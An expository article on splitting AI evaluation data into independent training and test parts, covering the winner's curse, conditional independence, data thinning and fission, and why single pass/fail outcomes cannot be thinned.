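# Splitting AI evaluation data into independent training and test parts when the data are dependent or shifted

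## What held-out evaluation requires

Held-out evaluation means judging a system, or a choice between systems, on data that had no influence on it. Developers usually divide a dataset in two. They fit, tune or select with the training part and leave the test part alone until they evaluate the result. Gal (2024), in *Towards a Science of AI Evaluations*, calls the ban on training with test data perhaps the most important rule in machine learning. Evaluators of large language models can break this rule unintentionally. Good test items are expensive, so people reuse them, and items are often so similar that even after a random split, one part contains information about the other.

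A benchmark might have 500 items, each a question, task or prompt with a scoring rule. If ten systems attempt every item four times, the results fill a table with ten rows and 500 columns, where each entry is the share of the four attempts, or runs, that passed. Truong and Koyejo (2025), in *AI Measurement Science*, call such a table a response matrix and treat it as the common form of all AI evaluation data. A system may be a language model alone or a model together with the software that gives it tools, and its score is the average of its row.

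### How data come to influence a system

Evaluation items influence a system most when it is trained on their content. Its parameters change in response to the questions and answers, and a flexible system can memorise them. Gal gives the example of a program that marks tumours in brain scans. If it were trained on every available patient and tested on the same patients, it would look perfect but could still fail on a new patient.

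Tuning leaves the model's parameters alone and changes the prompt, the worked demonstrations or the sampling settings. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, separate two questions that a tuned score can blur. One asks which configuration looked best on the items that guided the search. The other asks how well the whole procedure, tuning and then deploying, would do on fresh items. They write this second quantity as

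θ(B) = E[μ(W, â(B; D))],

where D is the sample of items the tuner works with, B its budget, â the configuration it returns, W a new item and μ the expected score on that item. The two questions have the same answer when nobody searches. Once a search reuses the items, the best observed score tends to exceed θ(B). The developer need not even see the items for this to happen. Competitors can overfit a hidden test set, Gal notes, from nothing more than being told whether the latest submission beat the one before, which is why competitions keep a further private set for the final result.

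When a developer chooses the best of several finished systems, the influence of the test data is easy to miss because the choice doesn't change any of the systems. Suppose a developer tests ten systems and reports only the highest score. Each score reflects both ability and luck, and the top-scoring system was probably luckier than average. The top score is therefore too high on average, even when each system's own score is right on average. Statisticians call this bias the winner's curse.

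### The size of the winner's curse

Neufeld, Perry and Witten (2026) measured the effect by simulation in *Inference conditional on selection*. They generated one normally distributed score, with standard deviation 1, for each of 100 candidates. They then picked the highest score and computed the ordinary 90% confidence interval around it (the score ± 1.645). Such an interval is meant to contain the true value in 90% of datasets. When all 100 candidates had a true value of zero, the interval contained zero in only 0.85% of 2,000 datasets.

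The interval can contain zero only if the largest of the 100 scores is below 1.645. Each score is below 1.645 with probability 0.95, so the probability that all 100 are is 0.95 to the hundredth power, or about 0.6%.

Real differences between the candidates weaken the effect. When one candidate's true value was 3.5 and the rest were at zero, the interval contained the winner's true value in 77.9% of datasets. When that candidate's value was 7, so that it almost always won, the figure was 88.8%, close to the nominal 90%. But these averages don't show when the intervals fail. In another simulation, Neufeld and colleagues set the best candidate at 4, and ordinary intervals contained the winner's true value 85.2% of the time overall. They did so 93.6% of the time when the best candidate won and never when another one did, so a developer who picked the wrong system would also get a misleading interval.

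How large the bias is depends on how much of the spread between scores is noise. For K candidates measured on fresh items, *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives the expected overstatement as

(1 − h²) σ κ,

where σ is the standard deviation of the measured scores, h² the share of their variance that reflects true differences, and κ the expected maximum of K standard normal draws (about 1.54 for ten candidates and 2.51 for a hundred). A crowd of candidates is not necessary, though. Consider a loop that keeps a proposed change whenever the measured score rises. Let one proposal truly lower the score by an amount e, and let the measurement carry noise with standard deviation e. Over all measurements the error averages zero. Among the measurements that lead to acceptance it averages about 1.53e, so a harmful change enters the record as a gain of about half of e.

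On real leaderboards, the bias is small in absolute terms but large relative to the margins people care about. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) estimate in *SOTA or Luck?* that selection accounts for about 0.9 points of the 79.2% that two tied systems scored on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software engineering tasks. The top score on that benchmark rose 13 times in 2025, and seven of those rises were smaller than 0.9 points. On 14 benchmarks, Xu and colleagues also ranked the systems on a random half of the tasks and rescored the winner on the other half, where it scored 2.38 points lower on average. Part of that drop comes from using fewer tasks, since halving the number of tasks makes the bias roughly 1.4 times as large.

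Keeping the items secret does not solve this problem. In July 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) announced a programme that tests models on datasets their developers cannot see, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program*. Secrecy is valuable because it stops developers from training on the items. But luck still inflates the top score on a secret benchmark, as Xu and colleagues point out, so an unbiased estimate of that model's performance needs either a correction or a second set of items that were not used in the ranking.

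### Independence, with and without conditions

Held-out evaluation works when the test part is independent of the training part. Two outcomes are independent when learning one does not change the probability of the other, so the probability of both is the product of their separate probabilities. Observations are identically distributed when they all follow the same probability distribution, as when an evaluator picks each item at random from the same large pool. Statisticians shorten "independent and identically distributed" to i.i.d.

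Sample splitting puts each observation into either the training part or the test part. When the observations are independent, it protects against any method of selection. Neufeld and colleagues explain that the distribution of the test part stays the same whatever the training part contains, so the ordinary formulas for averages and intervals remain valid. Developers may therefore explore the training part freely, change plans halfway and keep no record of how they made their choice.

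Conditional independence is a different property. Two outcomes A and B are conditionally independent given C when

P(A and B | C) = P(A | C) × P(B | C),

that is, when they are independent among cases that agree on C. Suppose a benchmark's author picks a topic by tossing a coin, algebra or geometry, and writes two items on it. A system passes algebra items with probability 0.9 and geometry items with probability 0.3, and within a topic its result on one item has no bearing on its result on the other. To someone who does not know the topic, each item has a 0.6 chance of a pass. If the items were independent overall, the chance of two passes would be 0.36. It is in fact the average of 0.81 and 0.09, which is 0.45. A pass on the first item lifts the chance of a pass on the second from 0.6 to 0.75, because it is evidence that the topic was algebra.

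If the first item goes in the training part and the second in the test part, a system that looked good because the author happened to choose algebra will look good again, and the test will seem to confirm a result that came from the same lucky choice. Gal advises keeping strongly correlated data in the same part, for instance by testing a cooking assistant on cuisines that its training questions did not cover.

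Repeated runs have the same structure. *Beyond the Singular* (2025) models a benchmark at two levels, in which each item has its own probability of a correct answer and each run is a draw with that probability. Runs on the same item are independent given that probability but dependent when it is unknown, because a pass on one run suggests that the item is easy. Whether this dependence invalidates a test depends on what the evaluator wants to learn.

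### Three targets

An evaluator may want to know how a system would perform on the same items again, on new items from the same source, or on items from a different source. NIST's *New Report* (2026) calls performance on the benchmark's own items "benchmark accuracy" and performance on the wider population of similar items "generalized accuracy."

A published driving theory test is a case where the same items are the right target, in an example from Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*. Most benchmarks stand in for a wider ability, and then the luck of which items got in matters too. Wang divides the variance of a single result to match:

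total variance = data variance + prediction variance.

Prediction variance is the spread between runs on a fixed item, averaged over items. Data variance is the spread between items in their pass probability. If half the items in a large population have a pass probability of 0.9 and half 0.3, and the 500 benchmark items are independent draws from it, the prediction variance is the average of 0.9 × 0.1 and 0.3 × 0.7, or 0.15. The data variance is 0.09.

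Averaging four runs per item cuts the prediction variance to 0.0375. The standard error of the system's score is then √(0.0375/500), or about 0.9 percentage points, for accuracy on the same items (benchmark accuracy), and √(0.1275/500), or about 1.6 points, for accuracy on new items (generalized accuracy). More runs can shrink the first error almost to zero, but the second cannot fall below 1.3 points without more items. Two systems can therefore differ clearly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy, as NIST illustrates with the science questions of GPQA-Diamond.

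More runs or more items from the original source will not measure performance on items from another source. The difference between the two populations is a distribution shift, and a random split of the original data cannot test performance under that shift because both parts come from the original population. *On Challenges in Evaluation Methodology* (Dhar, Peng and Søgaard, 2026) reviews 257 papers from 1981 to 2024 and reports a recurring complaint that random splits can give optimistic estimates and represent deployment poorly.

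The target also determines what has to be new in the test part. Suppose the ten systems in the running example all have the same probability of passing each item. Their scores then differ only by chance between runs, and the highest of the ten will overstate the true score by about 1.54 × 0.87, or 1.3 points. Four fresh runs of the winner on the same items remove that bias. If the systems instead find different items easy, the winner's score also depends on which items the benchmark happened to include. Fresh runs on the same items preserve that advantage, so only new items can reveal it. Memorisation further widens the gap between scores on the benchmark's items and on new ones, because a system that has memorised the answers will pass in every run. Its score correctly estimates its performance on those 500 items but is useless for predicting its performance on others.

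### Benchmarks, transcripts and logs

Benchmarks break the i.i.d. assumption mostly through shared sources. The 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified come from 12 code repositories, and a system that handles one repository well may do well on all of that repository's tasks. Systems are also not always tested on the same items. On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, Truong and Koyejo found results for only 88.8% of the possible pairs of 72 models and 1,055 problems, because older models had attempted earlier, smaller editions.

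Red-team transcripts record deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave. An attacker adapts each prompt to what worked before, so the attempts are neither independent nor identically distributed, and the goal is to select the worst outcome. Under Gal's procedure, the red team searches for the most harmful prompt on one set of questions and reports the harm it does on another. This avoids overstating the prompt's harm by scoring it on the questions used to choose it. However, a more persistent attacker may find something worse, so the true risk can be higher than the red team demonstrates.

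Deployment logs record ordinary use, in which a single user can contribute hundreds of entries, each message may respond to the system's last reply, and the tasks people bring change from month to month. The logs also come from users of the old system, who may differ from those the next one will serve. Dividing data by date, one of the safeguards Dhar and colleagues list, at least makes the test part resemble the future more than a random split does.

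### What a split costs

Even when sample splitting is valid, it leaves less data for both training and testing. Statisticians measure the loss with Fisher information, which expresses how precisely data can determine an unknown parameter. For the mean of n independent normal observations with known variance σ², the information is n/σ², and the standard error is one divided by the square root of the information. If a share ε of i.i.d. observations goes into the training part, a share 1 − ε of the information remains for the test. Splitting the 500 items in half raises the standard error for new items from 1.6 to 2.3 points and leaves the developer only 250 items for choosing between the systems.

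Assigning each observation to either the training or the test part doesn't work when each candidate has a single score, as in the simulation with 100 candidates. If candidate 4 wins in the training part, the test part contains no observation of candidate 4, as Neufeld and colleagues remark. They review thinning as a remedy, which uses added randomness to divide each observation into independent parts that can be recombined to recover it. Fission divides each observation into dependent parts, but the analyst knows the distribution of the second part given the first, except for the parameters of interest.

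## Thinning: dividing one observation into independent parts

*Data thinning for convolution-closed distributions* (Neufeld, Dharamshi and colleagues, 2023) gives a general method for thinning an observation that could have arisen as the sum of two independent quantities of the same kind.

### The algorithm

Some families of distributions are convolution-closed, which means that if two independent quantities have distributions in the family, their sum does too, and the parameters add. The Poisson distributions, a standard model for counts of separate events, are one such family. If two services fail independently, one with a Poisson number of failures averaging 10 a month and the other averaging 30, their combined monthly failures follow a Poisson distribution averaging 40.

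Write F(λ) for the member of the family with parameter λ, and suppose that the observation X follows F(λ). The analyst sees the value x and takes four steps:

1. Choose a thinning fraction ε between 0 and 1, which is the share of the information that will go to the training part.
2. Treat x as the sum of two independent quantities, one from F(ελ) and the other from F((1 − ε)λ).
3. Work out how the first quantity varies among the cases in which the sum equals x. Call this distribution G.
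4. Draw the training part X₁ from G, and let the test part be what remains, X₂ = x − X₁.

Neufeld and colleagues prove that X₁ then follows F(ελ), X₂ follows F((1 − ε)λ), and the two are independent. In nearly all of these families, X₁ has mean ε times the mean of X, and X₂ has mean (1 − ε) times the mean of X.

Suppose A and B are independent quantities whose sum has the same distribution as X. Drawing a total and then drawing A from its distribution given that total produces pairs (A, B) with the same probabilities as drawing A and B separately. Since X has the same distribution as A + B, drawing X₁ from G also produces such a pair, so the two parts are independent even if X was not physically formed by adding two quantities.

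However, the analyst must be able to draw from G without knowing the parameter they want to learn from the data. Counts and normal scores are two cases where this can be done.

### A count of 40 events

Suppose a system made 40 serious errors in a month, and that the count follows a Poisson distribution with unknown mean λ. Then G is a binomial distribution with 40 trials and success probability ε. The analyst assigns each error independently to the training part with probability ε, and otherwise to the test part. With ε = 0.5, the training part receives 20 errors on average, with a standard deviation of about 3.2. Say it receives 23, which leaves 17 for the test part.

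To check that the parts are independent, take the probability that the training part ends up with a events and the test part with b. It is the probability of a + b events in total, multiplied by the probability that the coin tosses divide them in this way:

P(X₁ = a and X₂ = b) = [e^(−λ) λ^(a+b) / (a+b)!] × [(a+b)! / (a! b!)] ε^a (1 − ε)^b.

The factorials of a + b cancel. Writing e^(−λ) as e^(−ελ) times e^(−(1−ε)λ) then gives

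[e^(−ελ) (ελ)^a / a!] × [e^(−(1−ε)λ) ((1−ε)λ)^b / b!].

This is a Poisson probability for a multiplied by a Poisson probability for b, so the two parts are independent. The coin tosses did not use λ.

Counts of 23 and 17 can be independent even though they must add up to 40. If the total is unknown, a large training count suggests that more of the events went to the training part, leaving fewer for the test part, but also that there were more events to begin with. These two effects cancel exactly in a Poisson distribution, because its variance equals its mean. If the counts vary more than that (overdispersion), the effect of the larger total is stronger and the parts are positively correlated.

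### A normal score

Now let X follow a normal distribution with unknown mean μ and known variance σ². The recipe is to draw X₁ from a normal distribution with mean εx and variance ε(1 − ε)σ², and to subtract it from x to get X₂. This is the same as drawing a noise term Z with mean zero and variance ε(1 − ε)σ², independently of X, and setting

X₁ = εX + Z and X₂ = (1 − ε)X − Z.

The means are εμ and (1 − ε)μ. Because X and Z are independent, the variances and the covariance follow directly:

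Var(X₁) = ε²σ² + ε(1 − ε)σ² = εσ²

Var(X₂) = (1 − ε)²σ² + ε(1 − ε)σ² = (1 − ε)σ²

Cov(X₁, X₂) = ε(1 − ε)σ² − ε(1 − ε)σ² = 0.

The original score enters both parts with the same sign, which adds to their covariance, while the noise enters with opposite signs, which subtracts from it. The noise has exactly the variance needed for these contributions to cancel. Zero covariance does not prove independence in general, but it does here because X₁ and X₂ are both made by scaling and adding the same independent normal variables.

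Suppose a system scored 62% on the 500-item benchmark, with a standard error of 1.6 percentage points for new items. With ε = 0.5, Z has a standard deviation of 0.8. If the draw is 0.6, the training part is 31.6 and the test part is 30.4. Dividing each by 0.5 returns them to the original scale, giving 63.2 and 60.8. Each now has a standard error of 1.6/√0.5, or about 2.3 points, the same as if the developer had split the 500 items in half.

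The same procedure works for the 100 candidates that had one score each. In their review, Neufeld and colleagues thin every candidate's score, pick the candidate with the highest training part, and compute an ordinary interval from that candidate's test part. With ε = 0.5, the 90% interval extends 2.33 standard deviations on either side, compared with 1.645 without thinning, but it contains the winner's true value 90% of the time whichever candidate wins.

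Statisticians used the normal split long before anyone called it thinning. Robins and van der Vaart (2006), in *Adaptive nonparametric confidence sets*, needed separate data for the centre and the radius of a confidence region. Their observations were not i.i.d., which made splitting the sample a poor choice, so they added randomness instead. Tian and Taylor (2015), in *Selective inference with a randomized response*, drew on sample splitting and ideas from data privacy, and selected models using a noisy version of the data. Rasines and Young (2021), in *Splitting strategies for post-selection inference*, based their inference on the distribution of the data given the noisy version, so the analyst no longer had to specify how the selection worked. Oliveira, Lei and Tibshirani (2021), in *Unbiased Risk Estimation in the Normal Means Problem via Coupled Bootstrap Techniques*, made pairs of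 noisy datasets to estimate how far an estimator is from the truth, and averaged over many draws of the noise to make that estimate more stable. Leiner, Duan and colleagues (2023), in *Data fission*, asked whether other distributions allow something similar. Their opening example divides a normal observation into X + Z and X − Z, where Z has the same variance as X. Apart from a factor of two, this is the split above with ε = 0.5. Outside the normal and Poisson cases, they obtained only dependent parts.

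### Other distributions and more than two parts

Convolution-closed families make the list much longer. The table gives recipes from Neufeld and colleagues' 2023 paper. In the table, Beta(a, b) is a distribution of random fractions between 0 and 1.

| Distribution of X | How to obtain the training part from x | What the analyst must know |
|---|---|---|
| Poisson | Send each event to the training part with probability ε | Only the family |
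| Normal | Draw from a normal distribution with mean εx and variance ε(1 − ε)σ² | The variance σ² |
| Gamma with shape α, often a model for waiting times | Multiply x by a draw from Beta(εα, (1 − ε)α) | The shape α |
| Negative binomial with parameter r, a model for overdispersed counts | Draw a probability from Beta(εr, (1 − ε)r), then send each event to the training part with that probability | The overdispersion parameter r |
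| Binomial, such as the number of passes in r runs | Draw the number of passes that a random selection of εr runs would contain | The number of runs r; εr must be a whole number |

For a binomial count, thinning amounts to splitting the runs themselves, so it cannot divide a single pass or fail.

Thinning can also produce more than two parts. With a Poisson count, the analyst sends each event at random to one of, say, five parts. With a normal score, the analyst can thin once and then thin what remains, or draw all the parts together from a joint distribution. The parts are mutually independent and add up to X. The analyst can then do a form of cross-validation, using each part once as the test part and the sum of the others as the training part. Averaging the five results gives a less variable answer than a single split.

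Neufeld and colleagues tested thinning on choosing the number of clusters in a dataset, which sample splitting cannot do. Clustering only the training observations gives no labels to the test observations, so there is nothing to evaluate. Thinning gives every observation a training part and a test part, so the label assigned to the first carries over to the second. They simulated data with four true clusters and with ten, as well as a table of 250 rows and 100 columns with ten underlying dimensions. When they fitted and evaluated on the same data, the measured error kept falling as they added clusters or dimensions, so it could not be used to choose the number. With thinning at ε = 0.8, the error averaged over 2,000 simulated datasets was lowest at the true number in all three settings.

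With ε = 0.5, thinning found both cluster counts but missed the true number of dimensions, because the weakest dimensions were not clear in half of the information. Neufeld and colleagues prove that a part with fraction ε carries exactly that fraction of the Fisher information about any parameter the recipe did not need as an input. For example, a Poisson count contains information 1/λ about λ, and the training part contains ε/λ. A larger ε therefore improves the choice made in training but leaves less information to test it.

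No single value of ε is best in general. *On Data Thinning for Model Validation in Small Area Estimation* (Kawano, Parker and Li, 2026) studied models that improve survey estimates, such as local poverty rates, when each area has a single noisy figure. When ε was small, the comparison favoured simple models, even if a more complex one would have done better with the full data. As ε approached one, the estimated error became extremely variable. The balance between these effects depends on the models being compared, so an ε that suits one model may not suit another.

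### Why thinning works: sufficient statistics

*Generalized data thinning using sufficient statistics* (Dharamshi, Neufeld and colleagues, 2023) drops the requirements that the parts add up to X and come from the same family. It requires only that the parts be independent and that a known function T recover X from them exactly.

Sufficiency explains why this is possible. A summary of the data is sufficient for a parameter when the distribution of the data, given the summary, does not depend on the parameter. For example, the total of two independent Poisson counts with means ελ and (1 − ε)λ is sufficient for λ. Once the total is 40, the division between the two counts follows the same coin-tossing probabilities whatever λ is, so the analyst could toss the coins without knowing λ. Dharamshi and colleagues show that T must always be sufficient for the parameter.

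Analysts can also use the result to find distributions that can be thinned. They start with independent parts whose distributions share an unknown parameter, find a sufficient statistic for that parameter, and work out the statistic's distribution. They can then split an observation with that distribution into independent parts of the same kind.

For example, suppose X is equally likely to fall anywhere between zero and an unknown limit θ. Dharamshi and colleagues divide X into independent parts whose maximum is X. To make two parts, the analyst tosses a fair coin to decide which part equals X, then sets the other to X multiplied by the square of a random number between 0 and 1. Someone who sees only one part cannot tell whether it is the larger. The same approach covers beta, Weibull and Pareto distributions, among others.

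Sample splitting is a special case of thinning in which the whole dataset is thinned and T pools the two parts and sorts the observations. If the observations are i.i.d., every ordering of the sorted list is equally likely, whatever their distribution. The sorted list is therefore sufficient, and the analyst can assign observations to the two parts at random without any assumption about their distribution. Thinning a single value requires a much smaller sufficient statistic. Such statistics exist only in special cases outside the exponential families, a large class that includes the normal, Poisson and gamma distributions.

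### Thinning compared with sample splitting

For i.i.d. observations, thinning and sample splitting divide the information in the same way. Neufeld and colleagues simulated 10,000 datasets, each with 100 observations and 20 possible predictors, five of which mattered. They selected predictors with the training part and tested them with the test part. The two methods selected the important predictors about equally often, and confirmed them about equally often.

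The methods differ when some observations are much more informative than others. Sample splitting puts each observation entirely in one part, whereas thinning divides it between the two. In a second simulation, with 42 observations and one extreme case that held most of the information, thinning did better because any sample split left either the training part or the test part with very little information.

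Thinning also lets an analyst draw conclusions about every observation. Dharamshi and colleagues give the example of a dataset on the 50 US states. With sample splitting, an analyst can evaluate a model only on the states not used to fit it, whereas thinning keeps all 50 states in both parts.

Thinning requires stronger assumptions than sample splitting. Sample splitting works for independent observations from any distribution, while thinning requires the analyst to specify the right family of distributions and often a further parameter, such as the variance. Thinning each observation separately also does not remove dependence between observations. A developer who has enough independent items to split, and who needs no conclusion about each one, therefore has little to gain from thinning and would add the risk of choosing the wrong family or parameter.

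### Independence over repeated datasets

The training and test parts are independent over repeated datasets, where each repetition collects a new X and then thins it. But as Kawano and colleagues point out, once X is fixed at a value x, the test part is x − X₁, so the two parts have a correlation of exactly −1.

The developer must therefore choose a system using only the training part. Someone who knows both the original score of 62 and the training part of 31.6 can subtract to find the test part, 30.4. If the full scores influence the choice, even informally, the test part is no longer held out.

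It also means that drawing new noise does not produce new evidence. Suppose the system's true score on new items is 60, but it scored 62 because the 500 items happened to suit it. If the developer thins that score thousands of times with ε = 0.5 and doubles each test part, the results will average 62. Repeated thinning averages out the added noise but not the chance error in the original score. The estimate is right on average over all the scores the system might have received. Kawano and colleagues make the same point about estimates of a model's error, which are unbiased over hypothetical datasets but not for the dataset in hand. Cross-validation has the same limitation.

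### Using the wrong variance

The normal recipe works because the added noise has exactly the right variance. Suppose the true variance is σ² but the analyst assumes some other value, s², chosen without looking at x. The noise then has variance ε(1 − ε)s², and the earlier calculation gives

Cov(X₁, X₂) = ε(1 − ε)(σ² − s²).

If the assumed variance is too small, the parts are positively correlated, and a system that scored well by luck in the training part will tend to score well in the test part too. If the assumed variance is too large, the parts are negatively correlated, and the test part will tend to underestimate the system that scored best in training.

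With ε = 0.5, the correlation between the parts is (σ² − s²)/(σ² + s²), where σ² is the true variance and s² is the assumed one. The correlation is about 0.05 if the assumed variance is 10% too low, and 1/3 if it is half the true value. Larger errors are easy to make. A developer who wants results that apply to new items, but thins with the standard error for the same 500 items (0.9 points instead of 1.6), will assume a variance of 0.75 when the right value is 2.55. The correlation is then about 0.55, so on average more than half of the chance error in the training part recurs in the test part.

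Some fields get the variance from outside the model. Survey statisticians, for instance, can calculate it from how they drew the sample, which is why Kawano and colleagues consider thinning well suited to their problem. In other fields, the analyst has to estimate it. Rasines and Young, and Leiner and colleagues, propose using an estimate and treating the parts as independent, which they justify with large-sample arguments. Neufeld, Dharamshi and colleagues (2024), in *Discussion of "Data fission"*, are unconvinced because thinning is most useful when there are few observations, or only one, and such data are unlikely to provide a good estimate. No method can thin a single normal observation when both its mean and its variance are unknown.

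Neufeld and colleagues suggest instead treating the dependent parts as fission and allowing for the correlation when evaluating the test part. This makes the analysis harder, and they still recommend independent parts wherever a recipe for producing them exists. They also prove that independence has a statistical advantage. If thinning and fission put equal information into the training part, they leave the same amount for testing on average, but under fission the amount can vary from one dataset to the next. Intervals widen sharply when little information is left, so this variation makes testing less efficient. One way of applying fission to a Poisson count has some chance of leaving no information for testing, which makes the expected width of the interval infinite.

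### When the right variance depends on unknown clusters

Sometimes the analyst must already know the answer to the research question to choose the right variance. *Practical limitations for real-life application of data fission and data thinning* (Hivert, Agniel and colleagues, 2024) identifies this problem in the analysis of single-cell data, which record the activity of thousands of genes in each cell. Biologists sort the cells into clusters and then test which genes differ between the clusters. Using the same data for both steps will produce differences even when the clusters are artificial, because the clustering algorithm forms groups that differ.

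Thinning could remedy this by using the training parts for clustering and the test parts for comparing the clusters, but only if the noise matches the variance within each true cluster. The analyst does not yet know the clusters, so cannot calculate that variance directly. The variance across all cells is usually too large to use instead, because it also includes the differences between clusters.

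Hivert and colleagues worked out how much damage a wrong variance does. They considered n normal observations with no real clusters, used an algorithm to divide the training parts into two groups of equal size, and compared the groups' test parts with a t-test. If the parts are independent, the test statistic centres on zero. If they have correlation ρ, it centres on

ρ√n / √(π/2 − ρ²).

A two-sided test gives too many false positives whether the correlation is positive or negative, because it detects differences in either direction. By this formula, when ε = 0.5 and the assumed variance is 10% too high, a test that should give false positives 5% of the time gives them about 6.7% of the time with 100 observations and 22.5% with 1,000. The problem gets worse with more data because the test becomes more sensitive to the artificial difference.

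In 1,000 simulations with real clusters, Hivert and colleagues found that thinning with the variance across all observations also hid genuine differences. Two parts of the same cell should be somewhat similar, because both reflect the cell's cluster, but the excess noise cancelled this similarity. The algorithm could recover the clusters almost perfectly from the training parts, but comparing the test parts often failed to show that the clusters differed. When the algorithm wrongly split one true cluster in two, the same noise produced false positives. Using the correct variance for each cluster solved both problems, but this required the true cluster labels. Thinning the data into three parts and using one to estimate the variance would not help, because the analyst needs the variance to do the thinning.

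The researchers then used real data on the 500 most variable genes in 454 white blood cells of one type from a single donor. Because the cells were all of one type, the researchers expected no clusters, so any significant difference would be a false positive. They estimated each gene's overdispersion, thinned the counts with the negative binomial recipe, and clustered the cells using all the genes together. The test reported a difference for every gene, a false-positive rate of 1. When they instead clustered and tested each gene separately, the rate fell to 0.05, the intended rate.

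That failure was mainly due to correlation between genes. Unknown clusters cannot explain it, because there was only one type of cell. The recipe makes the two parts of each gene's count independent, but the training part of one gene's count can remain correlated with the test part of another's. In simulations with 50 correlated variables, false positives increased with the correlation even when the researchers used the true overdispersion.

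Another experiment mixed two known cell types from the same donor, with 250 genes that differed between them and 250 that did not. Clustering one gene at a time with a single overdispersion estimate for all the cells controlled false positives but missed many real differences. Estimating overdispersion separately for each type also controlled false positives, and it found more of the real differences. The researchers could do this only because they already knew each cell's type.

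## Splitting pass/fail scores

Most AI evaluations record a binary result for each run, such as whether a program passes its tests or whether a model refuses a harmful request. This result follows a Bernoulli distribution, which means it equals 1 with probability θ, the pass rate, and 0 otherwise. Thinning can split a count of 40 errors or an average score of 62%, but Dharamshi and colleagues prove that no method can thin a single pass/fail result.

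### Why one outcome cannot be thinned

Suppose a developer could split an outcome into two independent parts that each carried some information about θ and together revealed the outcome. These parts would give evidence about whether θ is 0.9 or 0.3, the pass rates for algebra and geometry items in the earlier example. A pass is three times as likely if θ is 0.9 as if it is 0.3, so it multiplies the odds in favour of 0.9 by 3. A fail has probability 0.1 if θ is 0.9 and 0.7 if θ is 0.3, so it multiplies those odds by 1/7.

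The developer made the parts without knowing θ, so together they contain exactly the evidence that the outcome contained and must multiply the odds by either 3 or 1/7. Because the parts are independent, their factors multiply, and every combination of factors can occur. If both parts were informative, each part's factor would take at least two values, a smaller and a larger one. The product would then take at least three values: small times small, small times large, and large times large. A pass or fail allows only two, so at least one part must be uninformative.

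Dharamshi and colleagues generalize the argument by taking logarithms, which turn products into sums. They show that any function that recombines the parts of a Bernoulli outcome must work by addition. The sum of two independent quantities that both vary takes at least three values, so a Bernoulli outcome, which takes only two, cannot be split into such parts. A similar argument rules out thinning for outcomes with several categories, such as win, tie or loss.

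Adding normal noise to each 0 or 1 does not avoid the theorem. The right amount of noise depends on the variance, θ(1 − θ), which depends on the unknown pass rate θ. Even with the right amount, the parts would be uncorrelated but not independent. Adding normal noise works for a benchmark average only because the average of several hundred outcomes is close to normal. A developer with one run per item can still assign whole items to one part or the other, but cannot have every item in both parts with independent outcomes.

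### Repeated runs

Several runs on the same item make thinning possible. Suppose a system passes 7 of 10 runs, and each run passes independently with probability θ. To give the training part half of the information, the developer draws its number of passes, a, from a hypergeometric distribution. This describes how many passes turn up in 5 runs picked at random from the 10:

P(a) = C(7, a) × C(3, 5 − a) / C(10, 5),

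where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. The training part receives 3 or 4 passes with probability 0.42 each, and 2 or 5 passes with probability 0.08 each. If it receives 4, the test part has 3 passes in 5 runs. Over repeated datasets, the two parts are independent binomial counts, each with five runs and pass rate θ.

A developer who kept the ten outcomes can shuffle the runs and put five in each part, which also keeps each transcript with its outcome. Thinning is useful only when the totals are available but the individual runs are not, as when a leaderboard reports 7 passes out of 10. Thinning also requires the number of runs, because 7 out of 10 and 70 out of 100 are the same pass rate but split differently.

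With ten runs per item, the thinning fraction can be set in steps of 0.1, but with two runs only an even split is possible. Both parts contain the same items, so splitting the runs does not remove the chance variation in which items were chosen.

### Testing estimates when only totals survive

Economists often work with totals, such as the number of students in a school and the number who passed a test. Chen and Lei (2025), in *Compound Estimation for Binomials*, estimate many such pass rates at once. A small school's observed pass rate is noisy, so they pull each rate towards the average across schools. Where other data are available, they also use a machine-learning prediction to adjust it. They then need a fair way to compare their estimates with others.

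Chen and Lei use the hypergeometric draw to divide each total. Let θ̂ be an estimate of one unit's pass rate made from its training part, and let p be the share of passes in its test part. They score a method by averaging

θ̂² − 2pθ̂

over all units, with lower scores being better. The true squared error, (θ̂ − θ)², expands to θ̂² − 2θθ̂ + θ². The last term is the same for every method, so a comparison can ignore it. The middle term contains the unknown θ, but p can replace it, because p equals θ on average and is independent of θ̂.

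The same calculation would work for a benchmark. Suppose an item has 4 passes in 5 training runs and 3 in 5 test runs, and the average pass rate on the benchmark is 0.6. The raw estimate is 0.8, which scores 0.64 − 0.96, or −0.32. An estimate halfway between 0.8 and the benchmark average is 0.7, which scores 0.49 − 0.84, or −0.35. The second estimate does better here because its score is lower. One item is weak evidence, but an average over 500 items could show whether pulling estimates towards the mean helps when they are based on five runs. Estimates based on all ten runs are less noisy and need less pulling.

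Chen and Lei also derive a way to estimate the error without splitting the data, but it too requires at least two trials per unit, because squared error involves θ². With one trial, an analyst can only assign one number to a pass and another to a fail. The average of that estimate is a linear function of θ, so it cannot equal θ² for every pass rate. With two independent trials, the probability that both pass is exactly θ².

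### When runs affect one another

Splitting runs produces independent parts only if the runs are independent given the item. The parts add up to the original total whether or not they are independent, so checking that 4 and 3 make 7 doesn't test independence.

Weak dependence between runs can become strong dependence between totals. If any two runs on an item have correlation ρ, the totals from two sets of m runs have correlation

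mρ / (1 + (m − 1)ρ).

With five runs in each part, a correlation of 0.1 between runs becomes 0.36 between the totals, and 0.2 becomes 0.56, because random variation specific to each run partly cancels when the runs are added, but variation they share does not.

Runs are most dependent when they share a cache. Some evaluation software stores a model's reply and reuses it when the same prompt comes up again. Ten runs on that prompt are then ten copies of one run, so the number of passes can only be 0 or 10, and the test part repeats the training part.

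Agents often work in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment. If nobody resets it between runs, a file left behind by one run may help later runs, or a crashed server may make them fail. Assigning runs at random doesn't solve this, because it puts runs that affected one another into different parts. A developer with full records can keep all the runs from one sandbox session in the same part, but this isn't possible with only the total.

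Whether a single judge is a problem for the split depends on what the developer wants to measure. Suppose one language model grades every run and misinterprets the reference answer for an item, so that it marks correct answers wrong in both parts. The runs may well be independent given this judge, and if they are, the split is a valid test of how often the system passes with this judge. But if the developer wants to know how the system would do with other judges, this judge's mistakes are a chance error shared by both parts, and agreement between the parts is no evidence that the grades are right.

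### Fission: dependent parts with a known relationship

With only one run per item, a developer can accept dependent parts and allow for the dependence. Leiner and colleagues define fission as splitting an observation into two parts that together determine it. The developer must know the distribution of the training part, and the distribution of the test part given the training part, except for the parameters of interest. Thinning is the special case in which the two parts are independent.

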